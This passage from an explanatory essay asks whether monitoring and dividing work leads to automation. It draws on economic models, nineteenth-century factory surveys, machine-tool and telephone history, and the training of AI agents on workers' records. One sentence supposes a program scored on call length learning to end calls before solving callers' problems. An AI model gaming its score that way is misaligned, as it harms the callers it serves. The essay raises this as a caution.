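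Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work went to computers. For accounting clerks, the remaining work involved more problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their numbers in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock clerks were left mostly with counting, weighing and shelving. Their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Automating part of a job can therefore leave the rest to lower-paid workers, which gives the employer less reason to automate their work too.

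*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others, so the gain from automating a task depends on which other tasks machines already do.

Suppose a worker divides ten hours equally among five tasks, and the quality of each rises in proportion to the time spent on it. If a machine takes one task, the worker can spend 2.5 hours on each of the other four instead of 2, which multiplies their combined quality by 1.25⁴, or 2.44. The product improves even if the machine does its task only 41% as well as the worker did. Once machines have taken four tasks, the worker spends all ten hours on the last one and does it five times as well as at the start. A machine would have to match that higher quality to take the last task without making the product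 worse.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of exposure to automation, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers machines will displace. *How much of your job will AI take over?* (Camner McKay, 2026) reports a similar projection by economists Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann. If AI took over all processing and analysing of records, average wages would rise in occupations that do a lot of it, because workers would have more time for tasks such as negotiation. But people whose main strength was analysing records would tend to move to other jobs and earn less.

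### Why machines may take several tasks at once

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that smaller tasks always favour machines. It models a job as a fixed sequence of tasks. When AI does a single task, a person has to prompt it and check the result, but when AI does several in a row, which the paper calls a chain, the person checks only the last result. If one round of prompting and checking takes *t* minutes and the AI succeeds at the tasks with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the chain takes the person an average of *t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …) minutes, because the AI has to restart the chain after every failure.

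In one example, a person needs 25 minutes for the first task, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking its work on the third takes 4 minutes. If the employer considers each task separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three and only the third is checked, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI does the second task badly, so the person should do it if it is considered alone, but that would break the chain of AI tasks.

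Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in practice, using records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify the tasks people already use AI for. They used a language model to order the tasks in each American occupation. After controlling for the type of occupation or task, they found that people were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the one just before or after. The average chain was only 1.45 tasks long.

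Another prediction is that people use AI less when the tasks that suit it are scattered through the job. Data on 525 business processes, whose steps practitioners had documented in order, fit this prediction, but the effect was not statistically detectable across occupations. All these results are correlations, and the records show only that people used AI for a task, which is weaker evidence of automation than an employer taking the task away from them.

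In this model, the test of order could also mislead, because monitoring can come before automation without contributing to it. Improvements in AI may have little effect for a long time, then make a longer chain of tasks worth automating, so that the employer hands over several at once. A company might therefore monitor its staff for years without automating anything, then automate several consecutive tasks because a new AI model came out.

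### A job with five tasks

A worked example shows how handover costs decide which tasks an employer automates. A clerk handles refunds in five tasks, and a machine could do any of them at the cost in the table. Each time a claim passes between the clerk and the machine, in either direction, the employer pays 25p for someone to enter the details in the right format or check what came back.

| Task | Clerk's cost | Machine's cost | Lowest total so far if the clerk does this task | Lowest total so far if the machine does this task |
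|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect the returned item | 40p | 90p | 40p | 90p |
| 2. Find the order | 60p | 25p | 100p | 90p |
| 3. Choose the refund rule | 30p | 40p | 130p | 130p |
| 4. Calculate and enter the refund | 60p | 20p | 190p | 150p |
| 5. Settle any dispute by phone | 50p | 120p | 225p | 270p |

The last two columns give the solution. For each task, we take the cheaper way of completing the earlier tasks, including 25p if the claim changes hands, and add the cost of the task itself. The machine can start task 2 after the clerk has done task 1, for 40p plus a 25p handover, or after doing task 1 itself, for 90p. The first is cheaper at 65p, and adding the machine's 25p cost for task 2 brings the total to 90p.

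The job costs least, at 225p, when the clerk does tasks 1 and 5 and the machine does 2, 3 and 4. It would cost 240p if the clerk did everything, 255p if the machine did only task 2, and 250p if the machine did only task 4. If the machine did both 2 and 4 but the clerk kept task 3, the job would cost 265p, because the claim would change hands four times. The machine therefore does task 3 even though the clerk could do it more cheaply.

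Which tasks the employer automates depends on the handover cost. Below 5p, the employer automates tasks 2 and 4 and leaves task 3 with the clerk. Between 5p and 32.5p, it automates all three, and above 32.5p the clerk keeps the whole job. If managers introduce standard forms that cut the handover cost from 40p to 25p, they prepare the job for partial automation.

Now suppose the employer splits the job among five clerks, and each transfer between them costs 10p. This makes the machine more attractive, because it replaces four transfers between clerks with two handovers, one to the machine and one from it. But people with narrower jobs may also earn less. When one clerk did the whole job, the middle three tasks would have stayed manual if their labour cost had fallen by more than 10%. With five clerks, it would have to fall by more than 37%. Splitting the job can therefore speed up automation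 or delay it. If the employer does automate, it buys one system that recombines three of the tasks managers had separated.

### Where the two theories part

Economists and labour process theorists agree that employers divide skilled work to save on wages. Demirer and colleagues derive this idea, the Babbage principle, from a model in which an employer pays for every skill a job requires during every minute of it. A university, for example, pays a professor's rate for wiping the board, because finding someone cheaper mid-lecture would cost more than it saved. Both theories can also explain why an employer might divide the work without automating it, leaving low-paid people to do simple tasks by hand.

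Task-based models and labour process theory differ on what an employer does when a machine costs more than the workers it would replace. In a task-based model, the employer keeps the workers. According to labour process theory, the employer may buy the machine anyway to weaken skilled workers' control over production. *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work* offers an alternative to the routine-task account by treating the choice of technology as a social process within the company. This allows for motives other than cost, which the cost comparison in task-based models does not.

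Pasquinelli and the newer economic models also differ on which tasks machines take over. If Pasquinelli is right that machines copy the organisation of work, they should take over tasks much as managers divided them. If handovers and checks matter as much as they do in the newer models, machines should often cut across those divisions, and sometimes take over work that was never divided. Testing this requires task-by-task records of the same work before and after the machines arrived, such as the American survey from the 1890s that Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) analyse in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*.

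## Did dividing work come before mechanising it in the past?

American manufacturers were dividing work among more people well before most of them used steam power, but it is much less certain that dividing work led them to adopt steam. The best evidence comes from *Hand and Machine Labor*, a survey that Congress ordered in 1894 and the US Department of Labor published in 1899. No software managed these workers, so the survey can test only the older idea that divided work is easier to mechanise.

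### One product, two ways of making it

Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, sent agents to find pairs of establishments that made the same thing, one using old hand methods and the other the most modern machinery. The products were very specific, such as fifty dozen triangular saw files, each four inches long. For each product, the agents listed every task in order, with the time it took, the workers, their tools and any steam or water power. They then matched each hand task to the factory task or tasks that did the same work. Wright published 672 of these pairs, 626 of them in manufacturing, but admitted that his staff had no way of adding them up. More than a century later, Atack and colleagues digitised the tables and added up the results.

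One comparison is between a shoemaker who made a single pair of men's laced shoes to order and a factory that made 1,500 pairs. The agents scaled both to 100 pairs. The shoemaker's method had 72 tasks and the factory's had 173, of which 80 used steam power. Some of the extra tasks came from splitting old ones. The shoemaker selected and sorted the leather in one task, while the factory needed eight because the parts of a shoe no longer came from the same hide. Other tasks merged. The shoemaker used a round awl to lock the shank in place and a square one to attach the outsole, but a heavy sewing machine did both at once. For each customer, the shoemaker also spent 54 minutes carving a pair of lasts, the wooden forms used to shape shoes. The factory skipped this task by buying lasts in standard sizes.

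### What became of the hand tasks

The table gives averages for 610 pairs of establishments.

| From workshop to factory | Share of hand tasks | Share of factory tasks | Factory tasks using steam or water power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task stayed one task | 67% | 46% | 47% |
| One task became several | 13% | 15% | 62% |
| Several tasks became one | 11% | 4% | 81% |
| Several tasks became several others | 4% | 2% | 66% |
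| Task disappeared | 4% | – | – |
| Task was new in the factory | – | 33% | 37% |

The figures partly support the task-structure mechanism. When a factory had split a hand task into several, 62% of the resulting tasks used power, compared with 47% of tasks that had stayed the same. But the share was highest, at 81%, where several tasks had merged into one. In those cases mechanisation did not require dividing the work into smaller pieces, and an employer who had given each piece to a different worker would have had to recombine them.

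Whether split or merged tasks were mechanised more often depends on how one counts. In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) used a slightly smaller sample, grouped all the factory tasks that replaced one hand task, and counted the group as mechanised if any task in it used power. By this count, 48% of unchanged tasks, 78% of split tasks and 74% of merged tasks were mechanised. This method favours split tasks, because a hand task that became six factory tasks has six chances of including a powered one. By either count, factories used power more often for work they had reorganised than for work they had left unchanged.

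Marx's example of spinning, which inventors mechanised without first dividing the handwork, also looks less exceptional. A rough calculation from the table suggests that about 60% of the powered tasks with a counterpart in handwork matched exactly one hand task. For example, shoemakers trimmed leather with a sharp knife, and factories used a powered machine with the knife built in.

Even so, factories broke up the jobs. The average worker did almost half of the tasks that went into a product in the hand workshops, but 9% in the factories. A factory could, for example, have one worker do nothing but trimming without dividing trimming into smaller tasks. The most common pattern therefore fits a modest version of the claim, in which employers break up the job and machines then take over some of its tasks whole. However, the boundaries of those tasks mostly came from the craft, not from managers.

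A third of the factory tasks had no counterpart in handwork. About 15% of these new tasks involved running the steam engines, and about 20% were supervision and inspection, which factories needed because no single worker was responsible for the finished product. Some of the monitoring in these factories therefore resulted from dividing and mechanising the work.

### How much did the machines matter?

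On average, the factories needed about a seventh of the labour time that the workshops did. In the 2022 paper, power such as steam accounts for about a third of the gain on matched tasks. That share may be too high, because owners probably installed power where they expected it to save the most time. To correct for this, one of the researchers, an expert in the history of technology, judged from the verbs describing the hand tasks, such as "cutting" and "overseeing", which activities could have been mechanised by 1900. Using those judgements to predict where factories would install power lowered its estimated share to 24%. Two measures of the division of labour accounted for another 16% of the gain, though this is only a correlation.

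Power explains even less of the fall in skill. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode classified the workers by occupation and found that skilled people did about 44% of the matched work in the workshops but only 13% in the factories. Mechanisation explains about 16% of this fall. When they also accounted for the scale of production and the division of labour, mechanisation's share fell to 8%, while the division of labour accounted for about 46%. They do not claim that the 46% measures a causal effect.

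These results fit Braverman's view that employers can make labour cheaper by dividing it, but they do not show that machines then replace the divided labour. About 45% of the matched work in the factories used no power, and less skilled people did much of it by hand, faster than the craftsmen had.

Over the century as a whole, division seems to have come first. Atack and colleagues write that the trend towards dividing work was "clearly underway well before the widespread diffusion of inanimate power" in the decades after the Civil War. They have little doubt that better transport was a major reason, because it gave manufacturers larger markets. But larger markets also favour machines, as Maudslay's order for tanks showed. In the survey, a typical factory's production run was about fifteen times as large as a hand workshop's. Growing markets could therefore have led first to divided work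 and then to machines, without the division of work causing mechanisation.

Wright's survey cannot show whether a particular factory divided its work before buying machines or did both at the same time, because it compares different firms at different dates. The records of hand production were on average 27 years older than those of the factories, and for most products the agents had to find people who had once done the work by hand. Establishing the order would require records from workshops that had divided the work but still did it by hand, and the survey had only two categories, "hand" and "machine".

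The agents looked for the most advanced factories and the most old-fashioned workshops, which probably exaggerates the differences between them. The products were not a random sample either. The agents left out bicycles because nobody had ever made them by hand, and a survey of matched pairs has to exclude any product that factories made with machines from the start. Such products don't fit well with the claim that dividing work came first, since there was no earlier handwork to divide.

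### Recording a machinist

The data mechanism has a history too. By the early twentieth century, manufacturers of player pianos could record a pianist's performance on a paper roll and have another piano play it back. After the Second World War, engineers tried to do the same for metal cutting. The historian David Noble tells the story in *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984 (Noble, 2011).

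In 1947, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee of General Electric demonstrated a system called record-playback. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while the system recorded the machine tool's movements on magnetic tape. The tape could then drive the machine to repeat those movements to within a thousandth of an inch. The engineers expected they could erase mistakes, cut out the pauses in which the machinist checked the drawing, and play the tape back faster than it was recorded. Holmes's manager saw the system as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", which would let employers hire lower-paid people to load and unload the machines.

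In the rival method, numerical control, a programmer worked from the drawing of the part and wrote out every movement as numbers, so no recording was needed. This moved tape preparation off the shop floor, but it was slow and expensive, and early versions of one programming system needed professional mathematicians and the largest computers available. General Electric stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, when it took a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment. It sold only one complete record-playback system, which the buyer soon converted.

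Noble argues that employers and the US Air Force passed over record-playback largely because it left skilled workers with too much power. General Electric had lost a bitter strike at its Schenectady works in 1946, and its engineers developed record-playback there without telling the union. One of them, Earl Troup, later said that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", whereas numerical control gave it to management. A British trade union consultant who studied automatic machines in 1968 found that machinists kept control of the work only where they recorded or programmed it by hand.

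The choice between the two systems is hard to interpret as a test of labour process theory because they could not do the same things. Record-playback could make only shapes that a machinist could make, and the Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts cut along five axes. The system also introduced errors during both recording and playback, and the demonstration model contained about two hundred electronic tubes. Noble replies that machinists could already make more than 90% of the parts industry needed, and that further development could have fixed many of the faults.

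The cost comparison is just as hard to interpret, because the Air Force paid for much of the more expensive option. By the end of 1955 it had changed $100 million worth of orders to numerical control and bought more than a hundred of the machines for aircraft manufacturers to try. A manufacturer who accepted one did not have to give up profit to gain control over machinists. Noble makes a good case that managers disliked record-playback because it left power with machinists, but he does not show that manufacturers would have chosen it if managers had been indifferent to that.

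The book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology. Kuttner and Fallows both criticised its account of numerical control in the letters pages of the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, accepted that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting metal, but said these firms had fewer than 10% of the machines. Most were in small job shops, where Kuttner thought the machines had the opposite effect on skill. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but was much less persuaded by the implication that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

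Later evidence is mixed. According to *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, industries more exposed to computerised machine tools between 1970 and 2010 became more productive and cut production jobs, but union members were shielded from the losses. If employers hoped to use the machines to get rid of unionised workers in particular, they largely failed.

More important for the data mechanism, machine tools became automatic without recordings of machinists, even though engineers had built a working system that used them. A likely reason is that the drawing of a metal part already gives its exact dimensions, from which a programmer can calculate the cutter's path.

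### The painter and the robot

Robots were the exception, as Noble notes that record-playback "reigned supreme" in robotics until shortly before he wrote. *Robots and Capitalism* (Morris-Suzuki, 1984) describes a skilled spray painter guiding a robot's arm through a complicated job, after which the robot could repeat the movements indefinitely. The painter was almost certainly among the most experienced or efficient in that part of the factory. Japan had about 3,000 robots of all kinds in 1978 and more than 19,000 by 1982.

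Morris-Suzuki took this as a sign of a fundamental change. Braverman had written that workers cannot hand over their capacity to work, because muscle and brain belong to the person. Morris-Suzuki thought the painter had now come very close to doing so, since the employer could keep the recorded skill and use it without the painter.

Painting robots did copy a worker's recorded movements, and nobody had to split the job into smaller tasks first. Painting may have suited this method better than metal-cutting because a drawing of a car door does not show how to move a spray gun across it. But the employer already had the robot and asked for the demonstration to program it, not to manage the painter, so years of earlier monitoring would have added nothing. Operators could also program robots with buttons or a joystick, and the industry was moving towards written programs.

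A playback robot also captured less of the painter's skill than Morris-Suzuki's account suggests. It repeated one recorded performance, including movements that suited only the object being painted that day. A painter who sees that a panel is hanging crookedly will adjust, but the robot would repeat the movements recorded for an earlier panel. Modern imitation learning tries to overcome this by training a system on many examples, together with what the worker could see at the time.

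### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Telephone operators had a much narrower task than machinists or painters, yet automating it took most of a century. An operator connected one caller's line to another's at a switchboard. Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why automation took so long.

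AT&T seemed well placed to mechanise quickly. It had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well. In the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators were more than half of its workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that regulation cannot explain the delay. Being a regulated monopoly might have made AT&T complacent about costs, but regulators limited its return on capital, so investing in new equipment gave it grounds to request higher prices.

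Their main explanation is that the company's equipment, prices, billing, accounting and dealings with customers had all developed around the operators and depended on them. Replacing the operators meant changing the rest of the business too, and adapting the switch to fit it. According to a history of the system by the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, managers also thought human operators provided a flexibility and attention that machines could not. Automatic switching also meant that customers had to dial numbers themselves.

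The AT&T case is a problem for the task-structure mechanism. Connecting a call had a clear beginning and end, but AT&T could not automate it separately from everything that depended on it. The tasks a company gives its workers can be very small and still depend on one another.

The size of the market then determined where automation came first. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has 499,500 possible connections between two people, and one with 10,000 has almost 50 million. Connecting calls by hand became far more complicated as cities grew, and the automatic switch kept the cost of doing so from rising as fast. Village exchanges gained much less from it. AT&T mechanised more than half of the network between 1920 and 1940 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024, *Answering the Call of Automation*), but many small exchanges kept their operators until the equipment improved or the local market grew. Their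 operators did much the same task as those in the cities but kept their jobs for decades longer because they had fewer calls to connect.

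## How does a record of someone's work become a machine that can do it?

Unlike the painting robots of the 1980s, modern systems use many recordings to learn which action goes with which situation. Developers therefore need records of both the situations and the actions, but much of the data employers collect while managing people lacks one or both.

### From a screen recording to a working program

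Office work shows the steps most clearly, because software can capture nearly everything that a person at a computer sees and does. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe each stage of building a computer-use agent, a program that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They recruited people through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies to carry out tasks on their own computers. A background program recorded the screen, the mouse and keyboard input, and the labels of on-screen buttons and text boxes. They collected 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

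These recordings needed a lot of cleaning, since one task can produce thousands of tiny signals. The developers merged them into larger actions, so that a run of key presses became a line of typed text. They then paired each action with a picture of the screen. For clicks, they used the last distinct picture before the mouse began to move, because a picture from the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the right button, and the agent might learn to click wherever the pointer was.

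People then labelled each task as rejected, ok, good or excellent. An AI model compared the screens before and after every step and marked the steps that were wrong or unnecessary, so the agent would not learn to repeat them.

An agent trained on the pairs alone completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The recordings did not include people's reasons for their actions, so Wang and colleagues had a general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write out reasoning leading to each one. With this reasoning, more data and larger models, their best agent completed 45% of the tasks in an updated version of the benchmark.

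The last stage before deployment is testing, and what the test measures matters a lot. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that chose an acceptable next step 69.3% of the time in recorded tasks, but completed only 15.8% of tasks when it had to carry them out alone. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but long tasks give an agent many chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake in only 36% of attempts.

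### Making the recorded action probable

Imitation learning means training a system to produce the action a person took in the same situation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual objective for choosing among a fixed set of actions. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers, θ, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

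θ* = arg max Σ ln π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, θ)

Here *s*ᵢ is a recorded situation and *a*ᵢ is what the person did in it. Adding the logarithms gives the same policy as multiplying the probabilities and is easier for a computer.

Suppose a refund clerk pays two claims, then asks for a receipt on a third. One policy gives those three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336. Another gives them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.162. Training favours the first policy because the second would rarely ask for the receipt.

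The formula does not account for whether the clerk was right. If the clerk paid fraudulent claims, the system learns to pay them too, unless someone has labelled and removed those cases.

People may also handle the same situation in different ways. For continuous movements, developers often train a system to minimise its squared error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that this can make the system average incompatible demonstrations. If half the drivers in a yard pass a pallet on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the pallet. A manager who makes everyone pass on the left removes the problem, so standardising work may make its records more useful. This is one way the task-structure and data mechanisms could reinforce each other. But newer methods can learn several ways of doing a task and pick one, which makes standardisation less valuable.

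### Why small errors grow

A system trained on records of good workers has examples mostly of the situations that good workers get into. If it opens the wrong customer's account, it may reach a screen that appears in none of those records, and its next choice is more likely to be wrong as well. Researchers call the mismatch between the recorded situations and the ones the system encounters covariate shift, and they call the resulting series of mistakes compounding errors.

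Suppose an agent makes a mistake 1% of the time in familiar situations, but gets everything wrong after its first mistake. It will average about 2 mistakes in a 20-step task and 7 in a 40-step task. If it could recover after each mistake, the averages would be only 0.2 and 0.4. More generally, the error grows with the square of the task's length in the worst case, according to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026). Robots can do even worse, because errors in continuous movement can grow exponentially, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

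The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the method: developers let the system act, ask an expert for the correct action in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the training data and train again. The training data then covers the situations that the system's mistakes lead to, and the worst-case error grows only in proportion to the task's length. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a variant in which the expert takes over partway through the system's attempt and finishes the task.

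This limits what an employer can get from old monitoring records. A call archive from before the machine existed cannot show how a person would rescue a call that the machine has mishandled. Recordings of the best agents may contain especially few rescues, because those agents seldom get into trouble. Wang and colleagues stopped asking for error-free demonstrations partly for this reason. The most useful corrections come from people who supervise the machine after it has started work.

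The expert can also be another AI model. Li and colleagues used a larger model to correct two small ones that were learning to fix software faults. The small models then fixed 27.3% and 29.8% of the faults in a standard benchmark, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method. This works only if an existing model can already do the job better than the learner.

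### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the system makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. The objective is to maximize the expected score, even if a person would have acted differently. This method suits fixing software bugs because a computer can run tests on each attempted fix. *ComputerRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to agents that operate office software.

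A score gives the system much less information than a demonstration does. If an attempt takes fifty steps and fails, a single zero at the end does not show which step was wrong. If every attempt fails, the system has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore often begin with demonstrations and turn to scores later.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines both methods with human corrections. For *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), it started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then added demonstrations of the specific task. As the robot practised, people labelled each attempt a success or failure and sometimes took over by remote control to correct a mistake. A second model learned to predict how long the robot would take to finish from any point. The developers used these predictions to label each action as better or worse than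 expected, trained the robot on both kinds, and then prompted it to produce the better kind.

On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Amin and colleagues note that a system trained only to imitate can at best match its demonstrations, so it needs practice to outperform the people who demonstrated the tasks.

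Management can help with this kind of training even if it doesn't record how people work. If an employer has defined a good pick as the right item, undamaged and in the right box, developers can use that definition to score a robot's attempts. This belongs to the task-structure mechanism because the developers are using the definition of the task. But a target written for people may be a poor one for a machine. If a program gets a higher score for shorter calls, it may learn to end them before solving the caller's problem.

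### What a usable record contains

A record used to train a machine to imitate a worker should show what the worker perceived and did. It should also show the outcome, so that developers can leave out bad examples. Typical management records vary greatly in how much of this they contain.

| Record | What the worker perceived | What the worker did | How it turned out | What a machine could learn |
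|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS trace | Almost nothing: the vehicle's position, without the traffic or pedestrians | Route and speed, without most of the steering and braking | Arrival time | Which routes are fast, but not how to drive |
| Warehouse scan times | Which item and shelf, but not how the item lay | That the worker picked the item, but not how | Speed, and whether the item was correct | How long picks take, but almost nothing about picking |
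| Call recording with rating | What the customer said and how, but not the agent's screen | What the agent said, but not the changes to the account | A rating, and perhaps whether the customer rang again | Most of the conversation |
| Screen recording with clicks and typing | Everything on the screen, but not paper or conversations | Every click and all typed text | The final screen, which someone may need to check | Most of a task done on a computer |
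| Keystroke count | Nothing | How many keys, but not which ones | Nothing | Whether someone was typing |

A call transcript records most of the agent's task because the task is mostly talking. Each call contains many ready-made pairs of a situation, which is what the customer said, and an action, which is how the agent replied. The transcript mainly leaves out whatever the agent looked up or changed on screen. A pick rate of 100 items an hour, by contrast, reduces 100 different movements to one number. A robot needs data on where each item was, which way up it lay and how the hand closed around it, and even a large set of pick rates contains none of this.

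Even a detailed record loses much of its value when one part is missing. *Work2Skill* (2026) tested this with recordings of people doing 64 office and everyday tasks. An AI model turned each recording into a set of instructions, called a skill, for an agent to follow. GPT-5.5 fully completed 23% of the tasks without a skill and 48% with one. Removing any one of the screen images, the control labels or the keystrokes before the model wrote the skill lowered the success rate by 14 to 22 percentage points, which is more than half of the gain.

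Whether a record is useful for training a machine depends on what it contains, not on how intrusive the monitoring feels to the worker. A program that counts keystrokes may annoy workers a great deal and teach a machine nothing about their work. If the employer changes a setting so that the program saves what workers type and what their screens show, the record becomes useful for training, although the workers may notice no difference.

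### Office software that copies clicks

Employers were turning records of office work into programs before computer-use agents became practical. In robotic process automation, a software "robot" repeats a routine such as copying figures from an email into a form. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (de Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli, 2025) describes a method in which someone interviews and observes workers to find suitable routines, records their clicks and typing, and then specifies what the robot should do. The robot can then replay the routine, much as the record-playback machine tool repeated a machinist's movements.

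Task mining uses software to find routines in records of what people do on their computers. A day's log mixes many routines together, with no marker to show where one invoice ends and the next begins. People also copy the wrong cells and then undo the mistake. De Leoni and colleagues cut the log at actions that complete a routine, count how often each action appears in each piece, and group similar pieces. Their method recovered routines more accurately than earlier methods, especially when the log contained errors. But they tested it on nine artificial logs with random errors, which may be easier to sort out than the habits in a real office's logs.

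The same recording can serve both management and automation. Microsoft's *Tutorial* for its task-mining tool uses five sample recordings of people submitting invoices. The software calculates that entering the invoice details takes 53.6 seconds on average and shows which two people are slower than the rest. On the same screen, a button labelled "Automate activities" produces a draft program for the work. Microsoft lists automation, auditing and removing unnecessary actions among the tool's purposes.

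This links recording work directly to automating it, but the data mechanism is weaker than the one Ajunwa describes. The software drafts a program based on which applications people used, and someone still has to finish it. Nobody trains a system on the workers' judgement. Employees can also make and upload the recordings themselves, so an employer does not need a permanent surveillance system to get them.

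Language models make such logs more useful, because they can fill gaps that would stop a robot that only replays clicks. *Log2Plan* (2025) turned 120 logs, covering 21 hours of work, into a searchable collection of task patterns. Its planner combined patterns from several sessions to carry out longer jobs that none of the logs contained. With OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, a user performs a task once on a Mac and the company's agent Codex writes a reusable skill from it. OpenAI says this works best when "the steps are stable and the success criteria are clear". Work that a manager has already standardised largely fits that description. OpenAI also tells users to add "hidden preferences", such as naming conventions, afterwards, because one recording may not reveal them.

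### Assistants that keep workers' corrections

When workers correct an AI assistant as they use it, their corrections can serve as training data without a separate recording programme. In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use "expertise capture" to mean turning workers' judgement into part of the AI resources that their employer controls. They mention Meta's recording of employees' screens and keystrokes, but argue that the issue would remain if such monitoring stopped.

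In their example, an assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer, and a support worker replaces it with one offering an approved hardship exception. The system logs both versions. A quality team turns the worker's version into a model answer, which the assistant can look up when a similar case arises. Developers can also use the two replies as a preference pair to train a model to favour the worker's reply. They might use many such pairs to tune an adapter, a small add-on to the main model, and build it into the next assistant.

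A worker's correction becomes harder to trace or withdraw at each stage. Someone can delete a log entry or a model answer, but once training has spread the correction through an adapter's weights, nobody can reliably remove one worker's contribution. A rule that logs must be deleted after ninety days makes little difference if developers tuned the model on them in the second week. A worker who leaves loses access to the improved assistant, which the employer keeps.

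Ekelhart and colleagues assemble this sequence from techniques that others have tested separately, and they do not document a company that has carried out the whole of it. Each step is practicable, though, and the correction is an unusually good record because it contains the situation, the machine's bad answer and a person's better one. This is very close to what an expert provides in DAgger. Call-centre software that suggests replies to agents could gather such corrections whenever an agent ignores a suggestion and says something else. Algorithmic management and training the machine would then be the same activity. However, the machine is already at work when the corrections begin, whereas the claim usually assumes that it arrives after the records have been collected.

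### Do developers still need the employer's records?

General models have made an employer's records less necessary for ordinary computer work. In *Work2Skill*'s tests, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 78% of 286 common desktop tasks without a demonstration and 79% with one. Demonstrations helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its completion rate from 71% to 79%. Newer models may need less help with such tasks.

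Demonstrations helped more with the 64 tasks that depended on a particular user's circumstances. On these tasks, Opus rose from 42% to 50% and GPT-5.5 from 23% to 48%. A request to "submit my reimbursement" doesn't specify which internal website to use or which receipts to attach, and an agent is unlikely to find the answers in public text. Cullen and colleagues also expect employers to need their own data mainly for knowledge specific to the firm.

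Even so, *Work2Skill* created each skill from a single demonstration, and all 64 demonstrations together lasted just over two hours. When the researchers changed details of the tasks, such as the city and date of a flight, both models still completed about 9 percentage points more of them with a skill than without one. If two hours of deliberate demonstration can do this, an employer may have little need for years of monitoring records, at least for short tasks with clear outcomes. *Work2Skill* did not compare the recordings with a well-written manual, which might have helped as much.

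Developers can also learn from public recordings. Lu and colleagues collected 39,000 YouTube tutorials, which show the screen but contain no log of clicks or typing. They trained a model to infer each action from changes on the screen, using recordings from Wang and colleagues' tool, which include the log. The model extracted 1.52 million steps from the tutorials, and adding these to the agent's training data raised its success rate from 9.3% to the 15.8% mentioned earlier. *Watch and Learn* (2025) uses a similar method, and *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) has the agent consult tutorials while it works.

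The same technique could make some old management records more valuable. An employer with years of screen video but no record of clicks might now be able to recover many of the workers' actions. No such method can recover those actions from a keystroke count or a pick rate, because these contain too little information to infer them.

For physical work, general models and public video are weaker substitutes, because neither records the forces and joint movements that a robot has to produce. Simulation can supply some practice, but a simulator learned from data will be wrong in places. *Physical AI* explains that a robot planning with such a simulator may pick the actions whose results the simulator overestimates. Amin and colleagues relied on people operating the robots for both demonstrations and corrections. Warehouse scan records would have been no use to them, and a company that wants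 such demonstrations has to pay someone to give them.

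## Did app-managed drivers supply the data for driverless cars?

Ride-hail drivers work under some of the most thorough algorithmic management, and several companies now sell rides in cars with no driver. There is little evidence that the drivers' data trained these cars before 2026, though Bajgiran asserts that it did at Uber. The companies that built the first driverless taxis got their training data mainly from their own test cars or, in Tesla's case, from customers. In 2026 Uber began to collect driving data from cars carrying its passengers, using sensors that are not used to manage the drivers.

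### What the app manages

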